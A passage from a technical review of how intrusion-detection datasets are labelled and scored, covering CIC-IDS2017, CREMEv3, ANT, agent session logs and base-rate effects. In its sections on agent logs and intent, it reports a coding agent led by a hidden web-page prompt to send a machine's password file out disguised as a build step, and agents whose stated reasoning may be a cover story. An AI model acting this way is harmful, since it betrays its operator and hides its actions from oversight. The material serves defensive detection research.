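Researchers also disagree about what a correct flow is. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, note that commercial tools typically end a flow at the first FIN or reset packet. Engelen and colleagues' repair follows the TCP standard more closely, but it produces flows that a company's equipment might never record. Pekar and Jozsa also found single flows with over 100 FIN or reset flags in both the 2021 release and CRiSIS-2022. They used a different tool to make two more versions, one that ends flows at these flags and one that does not. The better choice for an evaluator is whichever matches the flows the detector will receive in use.

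Pekar and Jozsa trained random forests on five versions of the dataset, including the original, and got consistently high scores. These results need not contradict the "significant differences" in Lanvin and colleagues' title, because a detector can do well on faulty data by learning the faults. Overall scores can also hide large changes in small classes, as the table shows. Pekar and Jozsa warn that high performance can obscure flaws in the data. Anyone who reports a score on CIC-IDS2017 should at least say which version they used.

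### Malicious processes and their neighbours

Labelling host logs raises a different problem, because a malicious process interacts with many things that are not malicious, such as system files, shared logs and ordinary programs. Researchers who use host data from DARPA's Transparent Computing programme and its OpTC dataset disagree about whether to label only the malicious processes or also the things they interact with.

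Suppose an attack agent on the web server controls ten processes. These have direct links to 190 other processes, files and network addresses. The choice of labels can reverse the ranking of two detectors:

| What the detector flags | Score if only the ten processes count as attack | Score if the neighbours count too |
|---|---|---|
| The ten processes | Recall 100%, precision 100% | Recall 5%, precision 100% |
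| All 200 items | Recall 100%, precision 5% | Recall 100%, precision 100% |

A detector that missed all ten processes and flagged only their neighbours would have 95% recall and 100% precision under the broad labels, even though it identified nothing the attacker controlled. Even under the narrow labels, the false-positive rate would barely reveal the problem. If the log contained 100,000 benign items, 190 false alarms would give a rate of 0.19%.

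The argument for broad labels is that an analyst needs to know what the attacker affected. If the agent copies the customer table to a file, flagging that file is useful, so it would be unfair to count it as a false alarm. The argument against broad labels is that many neighbours have only a trivial connection to the attack, such as an ordinary system library that a malicious process loaded.

Broad labels also spread quickly if the labeller follows more than one link. For example, a malicious process may write to a log file that hundreds of ordinary programs later read. To avoid this "dependency explosion", Lupinacci and colleagues record the files and connections that each descendant process used but trace them no further.

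A reasonable compromise is to use three labels: controlled by the attacker, affected by the attack, and unrelated. The evaluator can then calculate recall from the controlled processes, count only unrelated items as false alarms, and report separately how many affected items the detector found. This takes more work, but it prevents a detector from scoring well by finding only affected items.

### Two datasets with ATT&CK labels

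CREMEv3 (Yudha et al., 2025) and the multi-source dataset of Niloy et al. (June 2026) label attacks by ATT&CK technique instead of using the broad classes of CIC-IDS2017.

| | CREMEv3 | Multi-source dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Network traffic, system logs and host statistics | Network traffic, Windows logs and browser activity |
| Attacks | Software runs predefined sequences | One researcher attacks and another plays the victim, following a script |
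| Benign activity | Simulated clients and a server | People using computers without a strict script |
| Source of labels | Logged start and stop times | The team that designed the attacks |
| What the labels record | The technique and the overall attack scenario | The technique behind each malicious event |

In CREMEv3, a configuration file lists the techniques of each scenario in order. One scenario attacks ProFTPD, a file-server program. It starts with reconnaissance and then checks whether the server is vulnerable. If it is, CREMEv3 exploits the flaw, secures lasting access and gains higher privileges. If not, the scenario stops, and the failed attempt stays in the dataset. Adding a scenario takes only a new configuration file, so the dataset is easy to extend.

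Yudha and colleagues tested eight standard classifiers, which had an average F1 score of 0.65 for recognising the technique and 0.54 for recognising the scenario. After they selected the most useful features, the scores rose to 0.96 and 0.83.

The labels make these scores hard to interpret. All records from one technique's window share a label, and some host statistics, such as memory use, change slowly. If the researchers divided the records randomly, records from the same few seconds would appear in both the training and test sets. A classifier could then score well by recognising when a record was made rather than which technique was running. Keeping each full run of a scenario in only one set would prevent this.

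The imbalance ratio, one of the paper's quality measures, is also unclear. Yudha and colleagues define it as the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, which can't be below 1, but they report a ratio of about 0.1. If they divided the other way round, the smallest class has about a tenth as many records as the largest, and a lower ratio means worse balance.

The multi-source dataset has 870 sessions of 20 minutes each, 70 of which contain attacks. It holds about 2.3 million events and covers 53 techniques. Niloy and colleagues labelled individual malicious events, a clear advantage over labelling by time because ordinary activity during an attack can keep its benign label. But 70 attack sessions are few for 53 techniques, and only about 15 of those sessions (21%) include an attacker moving from one machine to another.

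The attack sessions are also regular. The attacker starts the remote-access program after two minutes, connects to a control server by the third minute and begins stealing data at the fifteenth. About 1,500 of the control connections use port 1337. The benign sessions have no such timetable, so a detector could learn the port number or the order of events in the script. Niloy and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned the structure of the simulation instead of malicious behaviour.

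One paper trains three small language models on chunks of seven consecutive events. A chunk counts as suspicious if even one of its events is malicious. In the paper's example, a suspicious chunk includes somebody opening Notepad. The chunk label is therefore useful for raising an alarm but does not identify the event that caused it.

After training, the models classified between 89.9% and 97.0% of chunks correctly. Only 958 of the 10,606 test chunks were suspicious, so a program that labelled every chunk normal would have been right 91.0% of the time. The best model, Phi-4-mini, found 97% of the suspicious chunks, while Llama-3.2-3B found only 39%. Identifying techniques was harder, and Phi-4-mini's answer matched the reference exactly in 42% of cases.

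CREMEv3's labels are easy to reproduce but can be too broad, while the multi-source dataset's labels are more specific but depend on one team's judgement. For a future dataset, analysts could use logged times to narrow the search, then label the events within each time window.

### When the data contains the answer

Label leakage occurs when the data a detector has to judge contains the correct label or something that reveals it. Lupinacci and colleagues faced this problem when they used 347 Linux tests from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack simulations organised by ATT&CK technique. The command that launches a test appears in the telemetry and can include the technique's identifier, such as T1059.003, so a language model could copy the answer without examining the attack.

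The researchers replaced the identifiers with placeholders and masked the revealing file paths. They then asked models for five ranked guesses at the technique behind each test. The best locally run model, gpt-oss-120b, included the right technique in 66.6% of cases when it could consult ATT&CK descriptions. Claude Sonnet 5, accessed through the cloud, reached 90.9%.

Atomic Red Team is public, so even with masking, a model might recognise a command from its training data and remember which technique it belongs to. Lupinacci and colleagues reduced this risk by using a version of ATT&CK released after all the models were trained, so no model could have memorised the labels that were new in that version. But they concede that they cannot rule out memorisation for tests that stayed the same, so part of Claude Sonnet 5's lead could come from memory. Rewriting familiar commands to do the same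 thing in a different way would help to test this.

The labels also describe what each test was supposed to do, even if it failed. Of the 347 tests, 181 failed because of missing programs or insufficient permissions but kept their labels. With ATT&CK descriptions, gpt-oss-120b included the right technique for 68.5% of the failed tests and 64.5% of the successful ones. For the more specific sub-techniques, the figures were 31.1% and 60.4%.

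Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that an attack's general intention is often visible before the attack is complete. That is useful for stopping attacks early, but evaluators cannot use these labels to test whether a model detects that an attack failed. As with the "Attempted" flows in CIC-IDS2017, they need one label for the intention and another for the result.

Leakage can be less obvious in network data. The original CIC-IDS2017 files include the addresses and times that the institute used to assign the labels. Removing these shortcuts, as Leoste did with the Locked Shields data, does not remove all leakage. Engelen and colleagues found that their random forest could distinguish the leftover flows of different attacks by details such as header length, which came from the attack tools and were unrelated to the attacks' purpose.

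An evaluator can check which features a detector relies on most. If one of them has no plausible connection to the attack, the evaluator can remove it and retrain the detector. The evaluator may have to repeat this, because the detector can switch to another shortcut. Testing the detector on attack families absent from the training data is a harder check.

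## Using the agent's own records as labels

Most labelling methods for older datasets reconstruct an attack from external evidence, because human attackers seldom record every command they type. An AI agent's harness usually keeps that record automatically. The attack agent in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) leaves a log file for every run, and each line is one timed event, either an exchange with the model or a command with its output.

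An agent's log is good ground truth for evaluating a detector, which did not produce it, but weaker for evaluating the agent, which wrote some of it. The harness records commands, outputs and times, while the model writes plans, explanations and claims of success, so a labeller should rely on the harness's entries wherever possible. Only the agent's operator has the log, so the method suits cyber ranges and companies that audit their own agents. A defender facing an unknown attacker has only telemetry, as in the honeypot experiments by Pasquini and colleagues.

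### From a session log to labelled telemetry

In the three-machine network, the labeller has the harness's log from the attacker's computer, the company's flows, and the logs of the web server and the database. Turning these into labels takes five steps:

1. Align the clocks, so that a time in the agent's log means the same moment in the telemetry.
2. Cut the telemetry wherever the log shows a new action starting.
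3. Attach each piece to the action that caused it.
4. Name the action, for example "database login" or an ATT&CK technique.
5. Have a person check a sample of the labels against the raw records.

For the first step, the labeller can use events that appear in both records, such as the database login, and subtract the log's time from the sensor's time:

difference = clock offset + delay

The delay between the harness issuing a command and the sensor recording the first packet can't be negative, so the smallest difference between their timestamps across many events is the best estimate of the offset between their clocks. If the differences grow steadily during a long run, one clock is running faster than the other, and the correction has to grow too.

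Captured traffic is easiest to split by whole runs. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) captured traffic continuously and split it at the recorded start and end of each run. Splitting a run into separate actions is harder, because a connection that one action opens may still be carrying packets when the next action begins.

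Most errors arise in the third step. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) link a model's reply to an event on the machine by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event falls within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event. They tested the tool in case studies but did not measure how often it links an event to the wrong reply.

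Telemetry is much easier to match to the right run than to the right action. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each run its own container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, with its own recorder inside. In a test of 30 runs, three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in another run's log. But they label only whole runs, because their definition of a successful attack depends on all of a run's evidence and can't be applied to a single event.

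### Where the link breaks

Suppose the agent starts a long network scan in the background and reads a configuration file while the scan is running. A labeller who splits the traffic at the start of each action will label the rest of the scan "reading a file", an action that sends no packets. Tracing each connection back through its parent processes to the action that started them would fix this, as long as the host log records which process opened each connection.

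Agents working in parallel cause a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues monitored six software-development agents at once and collected 3,153 events, some from agents waiting for files that others had locked. When several agents act within the same half-second, timing is not enough to tell which one caused an event. Separate containers solve this for separate runs, but not for a single run in which a supervising model directs several agents. In that case, the harness has to give each agent an identifier and start its commands in a separate process tree.

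Timing and process descent both fail to link delayed effects to the agent that caused them. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a malicious script, schedules it to run every hour, and exits. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler starts the script, which connects to the attacker. The connection falls far outside any reasonable time window, and the script's process descends from the scheduler, not the agent.

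Bao and colleagues address this by attaching the label to the file. When the agent writes the script, the file receives an identifier for the model exchange that produced it, and any process that later opens or runs the file inherits that identifier. In a test of this attack, AgentLoupe traced the late connection back to the original exchange. The approach is promising, but the evidence consists of two case studies, and they have not measured how often labels spread too far or get lost.

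An agent may also describe an action it never performs. It may write that it will log in to the database and then do something else, or issue a login command that fails before sending a packet. The labeller should require a logged command before recording an action, and a trace on the target before recording an effect. If the database kept no logs, the effect should be labelled "unknown".

The reverse problem is telemetry that matches no logged action. *DiagChain* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing attacks from logs, has 11,300 pieces of evidence that its reference answers don't cite, and according to its documentation these are not necessarily benign. The same caution applies to agent logs. A labeller that marks everything unmatched as benign will mislabel any attack telemetry it failed to link to an action, and a detector that catches the delayed connection in Bao and colleagues' example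 will score lower for doing so.

### Evidence of intent

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text is weaker evidence for labelling intent than the commands the agent executes, because a second record can confirm a command's effects but not the agent's reason for running it. The agent may abandon the plan it described, give a reason that did not influence its choice, or repeat a cover story from its instructions. Stated reasoning can still help a labeller decide where to look, for instance when a command could serve several purposes.

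A command alone does not establish intent either. Bao and colleagues point out that whether adding a scheduled task is benign or malicious depends on the request behind it. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, an operator asked an agent to build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then sent the machine's password file to an outside server, in a command disguised as part of the build. The operator had benign intent, whoever wrote the web page had malicious intent, and the agent treated the theft as a build step. A single intent label would omit at least one of these facts, so a dataset should record who gave the instruction separately from what the agent did.

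King and colleagues show how much this choice can affect a detector's score. They tampered with tools and files that agents used, and counted a run as malicious only if the recorded evidence showed the attack's effect. For some attacks, it could be enough that the agent repeated a planted instruction in its reply, so a run could be labeled malicious even if the agent never acted on the instruction.

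They then tried broader definitions and measured the change in AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen benign item. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Adding runs in which the agent had used the tampered item without the expected effect changed AUROC by between −0.045 and +0.010. When they also added runs in which the agent had never used the item, AUROC fell by 0.081 to 0.179. The attack never started in those runs, so there was little to detect, and the fall is hardly evidence of a flaw in the detectors.

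### How Li and colleagues built ANT

The ANT dataset by Li and colleagues applies the five steps on a large scale. It covers 659 instances of 20 tasks, which the researchers ran with five combinations of model and harness (Claude Code, Codex or Qwen Code). Collecting the data cost $2,176.50.

| Scenario | Runs | Flows | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data work | 516 | 20,471 | 8,689 |
| General questions | 1,014 | 88,814 | 9,359 |
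| Scientific evidence | 853 | 42,975 | 5,044 |
| Operating applications | 315 | 69,062 | 7,587 |
| Cybersecurity misuse | 416 | 55,095 | 9,370 |
| Total | 3,114 | 276,417 | 40,049 |

Each run had its own virtual network, so traffic from simultaneous runs could not mix. The researchers captured every packet and cut the traffic at the start time of each step in the session log. If a connection continued past a cut, they divided its packets between the two segments. This rule keeps the cuts simple, but it mislabels a background scan that continues past a cut.

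A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then named each step. Its instructions were to read the messages, tool calls and results, describe the observed behaviour, and say so if the evidence was ambiguous. The model also used the surrounding task as context, which helps it interpret short messages. But with that context, it could label the same web request "API probing" in an attack and "API query" in a harmless task.

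Some segments don't correspond to an action. Two of the largest classes, "conversation input" and "task prompt", make up 5,033 segments, or 12.6% of the total, and another 213 are labelled "planning". These labels describe what a message contained, but the packets in these segments are probably mostly traffic between the harness and its model.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced 3,295 different names. Li and colleagues reduced these to a usable 47 groups by converting each name into a list of numbers representing its meaning and running a clustering algorithm on the results. They revised names and groups with AI assistance until a manual spot check of 2,000 samples found "no substantial errors".

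The groups are weakly separated. Their average silhouette, which compares how close each name is to its own group and to the nearest other group, is about 0.157 on a scale from −1 to 1. Repeating the clustering from different random starting points gave an adjusted Rand index of about 0.51, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The 47 classes are therefore one reasonable way to divide the names, but another starting point would have put many names in different classes.

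This makes errors on the segments hard to interpret. Eight detectors assigned between 35.5% and 46.2% of the 2,101 test segments to the right class, compared with 25.1% for always answering "search". They labelled 37 of the 204 "browser fetch" segments as "search", which could mean that the detectors are weak or that the two classes overlap. The test set barely covers rare classes. Thirteen of the 47 classes have five or fewer test segments, and one has none.

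### What the malicious-run test measures

The test of whether a run is malicious uses labels that come from the task, not from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table adds two more of the 13 methods to the FlowLens and AWF results above, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every run benign | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
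| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| TFusion | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |

Deep Fingerprinting's 85% recall is clearly better than FlowLens's 20%. Even with only 20 malicious runs, the 95% Wilson intervals (64–95% and 8–42%) do not overlap. Li and colleagues conclude that abusive behaviour leaves identifiable signatures in network traffic. That is true for these tasks, captured in this way, but there are several reasons to doubt that they are signatures of malice.

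The malicious class has three tasks: attacking Juice Shop, writing attack code, and trying to escape a restricted Python environment. Four of the detectors, including TFusion, caught nearly all the Juice Shop runs and none of the other malicious runs. Their overall recall of 25–30% therefore mostly reflects how many of the 20 runs were Juice Shop runs. If there had been twice as many among the 20, the same detectors would have scored about twice as high.

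Deep Fingerprinting was developed to identify which website a person is visiting over an encrypted connection, using only the direction of each packet. A method that can tell known websites apart can plausibly tell known tasks apart too. Pouryousef and colleagues identified which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on from encrypted traffic alone, with up to 90.7% accuracy. None of the ten was a cyberattack, so their classifier was identifying the type of task rather than detecting attacks.

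A detector can easily take this shortcut on ANT. Li and colleagues assigned runs to the training and test sets at random within each task, so a detector sees all 20 tasks in training. Each task instance has almost five runs on average, so many test runs probably repeat a training instance with another model or on another attempt. Misuse runs are also longer, averaging 22.5 segments compared with 11.4 for benign runs, so a detector could get part of its score from length alone.

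Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how such a split affects detectors that read an agent's tool calls. A detector using only tool names and similar metadata had an AUROC of 0.898 with a random split, but 0.640 when no task appeared in both the training and test sets. A detector that also read the content of the calls fell only from 0.992 to 0.891, so content seems to include some evidence of attack that carries over to new tasks. ANT's detectors have no access to content, so they are closer to the metadata-only detector.

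Keeping tasks separate may not stop a detector from learning to recognise the model, because the attacks in Zavrak's main dataset all target one model while the benign runs come from eight. ANT may have a milder version of this problem, because Li and colleagues left out runs in which the agent only refused. If some of the five combinations refused more often than others, those combinations would be rarer among the malicious runs.

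A benchmark that a detector was not trained on is a harder test. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on one benchmark of hijacked agents and tested them on another. AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of these detectors reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty does not explain the poor transfer. These detectors read tool calls instead of packets, and no comparable result exists for ANT.

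ANT could support a better test without new data. Researchers could leave out one misuse task and a similar benign task, such as writing attack code and ordinary programming, train on the rest, and test on the pair. If Deep Fingerprinting caught most of the attack-code runs without flagging the programming runs, that would be evidence that it recognises more than the task.

Even a good result would apply only to the agent's side of the network. Much of what the sensor records there is traffic between the harness and its model, which a victim never sees. Li and colleagues retrained eight detectors on parts of the traffic to recognise the five scenarios. Using only model traffic raised average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while removing it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Repeating this for malicious and benign runs would show roughly how much evidence a defender would have without the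 model traffic. For two of the three misuse tasks, the defender would probably have none, because only the Juice Shop task has a target on a network.

### Language models as annotators

Using a language model was practical because people could not easily have named 40,049 segments. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, two researchers checked every attack instance using graphs of how information moved between processes, files and machines. Checking by hand is safer, but it does not scale to ANT's size.

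A model annotator also needs a suitable summary of the evidence. When Lupinacci and colleagues asked models to name ATT&CK techniques, the models were least accurate with raw logs, which often exceeded their context windows, and more accurate with a condensed graph of the attack.

Agreement between experts sets a practical limit on how well anyone can judge a model's labels. For ATT&CK techniques in written reports, *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 between people, and *CTI2TTP* (2026) gives 0.74 to 0.76. People can disagree when a sentence implies a technique without naming it. Agent logs should cause less disagreement because they contain the actual commands, but a command can still serve more than one technique.

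Some models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), average kappa on 228 fraud reports was 0.69 between model and human and 0.68 between two humans. The title of *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) indicates a less encouraging result for another kind of text. Neither result can be assumed to hold for attack logs, so dataset builders need to measure agreement on their own data.

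They also need to measure agreement before the annotators discuss their answers. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), experts scored analyses of web attacks, and their initial kappas for the total score were only 0.223 to 0.409. After they agreed on how to apply the scale, the kappas rose to between 0.929 and 0.967. The later values show that the experts could reach a common view, but the initial ones are a better guide to how a new expert would score the analyses without that discussion.

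High agreement is misleading if the annotator and the system under evaluation make the same mistakes. Suppose an annotating model and a detector are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no labels. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of items, which understates the detector's true accuracy of 90%. If they are wrong on exactly the same items, they agree on 100%, and the detector gets a perfect score despite its errors.

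Models from one family may well share errors. Abbasi and colleagues ran one monitor on a Llama model and noted that a model of the same type had generated the traces in one of their benchmarks, so they based their main claims about the monitor on the other benchmark. In ANT, one of the five agent combinations used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is related to the model that named the steps. The naming model might be more likely to accept a mistaken account of what a command had achieved from a related agent than from an unrelated one, although nobody appears to have tested this.

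A second annotator model from another developer would help. People could then review every case where the two models disagree, plus a random sample of the cases where they agree, since both could have made the same error.

The number of labels to check depends on the error rate people want to rule out. If a random sample of n labels contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For ANT's 2,000 samples, that bound is 0.15%, or about 60 segments in the whole dataset. The bound assumes that the samples were random and that the reviewers drew new ones after each round of corrections. It also covers only "substantial" errors, a term Li and colleagues do not define.

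The limit for a single class can be much weaker. ANT has 496 segments of SQL injection and 116 of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page. A random sample of 2,000 segments would contain about 25 SQL injection segments and six cross-site scripting segments. Finding no errors in them would still be compatible with error rates of up to 11% for SQL injection and 39% for cross-site scripting.

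It would be better to divide the sample evenly between classes. With 47 classes, 2,000 checks allow about 42 for each, enough to bring the limit down to around 7%, and reviewers could check all 31 segments of the smallest class. They should also spread the checks over many runs, because one misread log can produce a whole series of wrong labels. If the reviewers expect to find errors and want to estimate how common they are, the sample size is

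n = p(1 − p)(1.96 / E)²

where p is the expected error rate and E is the margin of error. Estimating a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes 456 labels, and doing so for each class takes that many per class. Kappa needs enough positive cases as well. In the fraud study, the two questions on which people agreed least each had fewer than 30, too few for a stable value.

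## Scoring the detectors

Two evaluators with the same alerts and the same correct labels can report very different scores for a detector, because each must decide what counts as one attack and what counts as one false alarm.

### What counts as one detection

Suppose an attacker sends an agent against the three-machine network four times in a week. In the first run, the agent floods the web server with login attempts, fails to get in, and leaves 940 attack events in the log. In each of the other three, it breaks into the web server, logs in to the database and reads the customer table, leaving only 20 attack events across the two machines. A detector flags 930 events from the failed run and none from the others.

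| Unit | In the record | Detected | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |
| Host | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Run | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Campaign | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The detector missed every attack that succeeded, which nobody would guess from an event recall of 93% or a campaign recall of 100%.

Precision also depends on the unit counted. Suppose the detector also flags 20 harmless events at different times during the week. Its precision by event is 930 / 950, or 98%. If the security team's software groups neighbouring alerts into one case, the 930 true alerts become a single case and the 20 false ones stay separate, so precision by case is 1 / 21, or about 5%.

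Each unit suits a different decision. Someone cleaning up after an attack needs the individual events, while someone deciding which machine to disconnect needs the hosts. Scores become hard to interpret when the evaluator counts attacks in one unit and false alarms in another.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* introduces AuditBench, a benchmark that divides long logs into chunks, usually of 400 lines, so that each fits into a language model's input. In one of its tasks, an attack scenario counts as detected if the model flags any of its chunks, but every flagged chunk in a benign scenario counts as a separate false alarm. On the OpTC data, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected all five attacks and flagged 116 of 145 benign chunks, or 80%. The attack scenarios have three to seven chunks each, so a program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would also detect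 all five about 99% of the time.

Changing the chunk size also changes the score. With 200-line chunks, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 26 of 39 benign chunks in the laboratory data, a false-positive rate of 67%. With 1,600-line chunks, it flagged all seven benign chunks, a rate of 100%, although an analyst would have had far fewer alarms to read.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) calculates recall by attack and precision by alert in a simulated company network. It separately counts "dossiers", each of which collects a day's alerts about one person, machine or other entity. In one test, a language model reviewed alerts and closed 109 that contained events from real attacks. Counted by alert, these were 109 mistakes, but the analysts lost none of the attacks because each had another alert that stayed open. On three new simulated networks, however, the model did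 lose four attacks.

### Detecting an attack in time

An alert that arrives after the agent has copied the customer table still counts as a detection in every unit above. To measure whether it came in time, the evaluator can use the attacker's timed record to calculate

margin = time the attacker reaches the goal − time the defender receives the alert

Suppose the agent first contacts the web server at 10:00, breaks in at 10:40 and reads the table at 11:00. An alert at 10:45 has a margin of 15 minutes, and an alert at 11:20 has a margin of −20 minutes. Both detect the run, but only the earlier one gives the defender a chance to protect the data.

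Detection delay should be measured until the alert reaches a person or program that can act on it. Canale found that when traffic exceeded a detector's capacity, queueing the extra events lost none of them but left the detector hours behind, a delay that recall alone would not reveal. Having a language model review each alert added only 0.9 to 6.1 seconds.

Some methods, as researchers test them, cannot give a useful warning. On ANT, FlowLens combined its classifications of a run's flows into a verdict on the run, so the final verdict was available only when the run had ended. A fairer test of early warning would give the detector the first five minutes of a run, then the first ten, and so on.

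An average margin can be misleading because it leaves out the runs the detector missed. A detector that catches only slow attacks may have an excellent average. A better measure is the share of all successful attack runs in which the alert came before the attack reached its goal. Failed attacks should be counted separately because they have no deadline. The evaluator also has to hold detectors to a fixed false-alarm rate, since a program that raised an alarm every five minutes would be credited with detecting every attack within five minutes.

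A detector's score also depends on when it scans. *Detecting Shadow AI* acknowledges that its detector scanned each computer in the seconds after an agent started, which favoured detection. A scan at a random time might miss an agent that had already finished.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a detector examines N items, of which a share b are attacks. If its recall is r and its false-positive rate is f, it flags rbN attacks and f(1 − b)N benign items. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

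precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an alarm during an attack to the probability of an attack given an alarm. Axelsson (2000) used it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to show that false alarms are the main limit on a detector's usefulness. He imagined a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records, so b is 0.00002.

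With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 benign records, about two-thirds of the alarms at this site are real. Reducing recall to 70% lowers precision only to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 lowers precision to 2%, even with perfect recall.

Axelsson thought a security officer would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. The exact tolerance is uncertain, but few people would keep investigating if 98 alarms in 100 were false.

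The same formula changes the picture for Deep Fingerprinting, which caught 85% of the malicious runs in ANT and raised two false alarms in 189 benign runs. In that test, 17 of its 19 alarms were real, a precision of 89%. But almost one run in ten was malicious. If only one run in 10,000 were malicious, precision would be

(0.85 × 0.0001) / (0.85 × 0.0001 + (2/189) × 0.9999) ≈ 0.008

In a million runs, 100 of them attacks, the detector would catch 85 attacks and raise about 10,600 false alarms, so only about 0.8% of its alarms would be real. For half its alarms to be real, it could raise only one false alarm in about 12,000 benign runs. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 35,000 benign runs with no false alarms.

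FlowLens raised no false alarms in the same 189 runs, but by the 3/n rule its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. A detector with that rate would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 189 independent benign runs. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, then at FlowLens's recall of 20%, anywhere from about 0.1% to 100% of its alarms could be real. Many of the runs repeat the same tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

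In AuditBench, Llama 4 Maverick flagged none of the 21 benign chunks in the laboratory data, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 13%. On OpTC, it flagged 24 of 145 benign chunks, or 17%.

Test sets with a high proportion of attacks inflate precision in other fields too. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) tests an AI auditor for energy-forecasting systems on 18 windows (stretches of log) with attacks and 180 without. The auditor found 14 attacks and raised five false alarms, a precision of 73.7%. If one window in 1,000 contained an attack, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 2.7%. The paper's figure of 0.17 false alarms a day is low partly because the test had only six benign windows a day.

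Some evaluators use a single measure that benign items cannot dominate as easily as they dominate accuracy. *HIDBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models as detectors on host logs, uses the Matthews correlation coefficient alongside precision and the false-positive rate:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. On ANT, FlowLens scores 0.43 and Deep Fingerprinting 0.86, a much clearer difference than the one between their accuracies of 92.3% and 97.6%. But MCC also depends on the base rate. At one attack per 10,000 runs, Deep Fingerprinting's MCC would fall to 0.08. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately lets readers calculate precision for their own networks.

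### How many alarms analysts can read

A security team has time for only a certain number of alarms a day, whatever the false alarm rate. Beznosov (2012), in the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, quotes Axelsson's advice to judge false alarms against the number of intrusions a team expects to detect, rather than the number of false alarms that could have occurred.

Canale measures how many attacks a detector finds before it has raised ten false alarms a day. His simulation, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, has 200 people, about 415,000 events a day and 26 types of attack.

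| Method | Recall at its own threshold | False alarms a day | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures: fixed patterns for single events | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Baselines: departures from normal behaviour | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Fusion: combined weak signals, with less weight for rules that fire often | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Tuned graph fusion: also uses links between people, machines and programs | 71% | 19 | 71% |

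The signatures have the highest recall only if we ignore the analysts' time. When Canale made the network ten times as large, another fusion method's recall for the same amount of analyst time fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack competed with far more background activity. A result from a small range may therefore not hold in a large company.

False alarms are only part of the workload. The complete system that Canale recommends, which adds a language model to review alerts, raised 5.8 false alarms a day but produced about 91 dossiers a day, which would take 15 hours to read at ten minutes each. Fewer than five of the 91 contained no attack activity, but the simulation included roughly 46 attacks a day. A company with one attack a month would have far fewer dossiers, and nearly all of them would be false alarms.

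Choosing the alarm threshold can also give a detector an unfair advantage. The evaluator needs the test labels to find the recall within ten false alarms, and a defender does not have those labels. Canale therefore repeated the comparison, fixing the thresholds on three simulated networks and testing them on seven others. The tuned fusion methods kept almost all their recall, but each exceeded ten false alarms a day on at least two of the seven networks.

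Canale calls his positive results best cases, because the simulated network records every kind of log and usually has complete information linking accounts to machines. On one set of real login records, his methods found the attackers within the alarm budget only once.

### Shortcuts in the test data

Shortcuts like those in CIC-IDS2017 can also inflate a detector's score. The problem is older than AI agents, and *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) discusses it. Attack agents make careful test design more important because researchers can easily generate thousands of runs that share the same model, tools and network.

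The most basic mistake is to split flows at random between the training and test sets, which may be the problem with CREMEv3. If a run produces 50 flows and 80% of all flows go into the training set, each test flow will have about 40 others from its own run in training.

| What the training and test data share | What the detector may learn | A harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of the same run | Details of that run | Keep each run entirely in one set |
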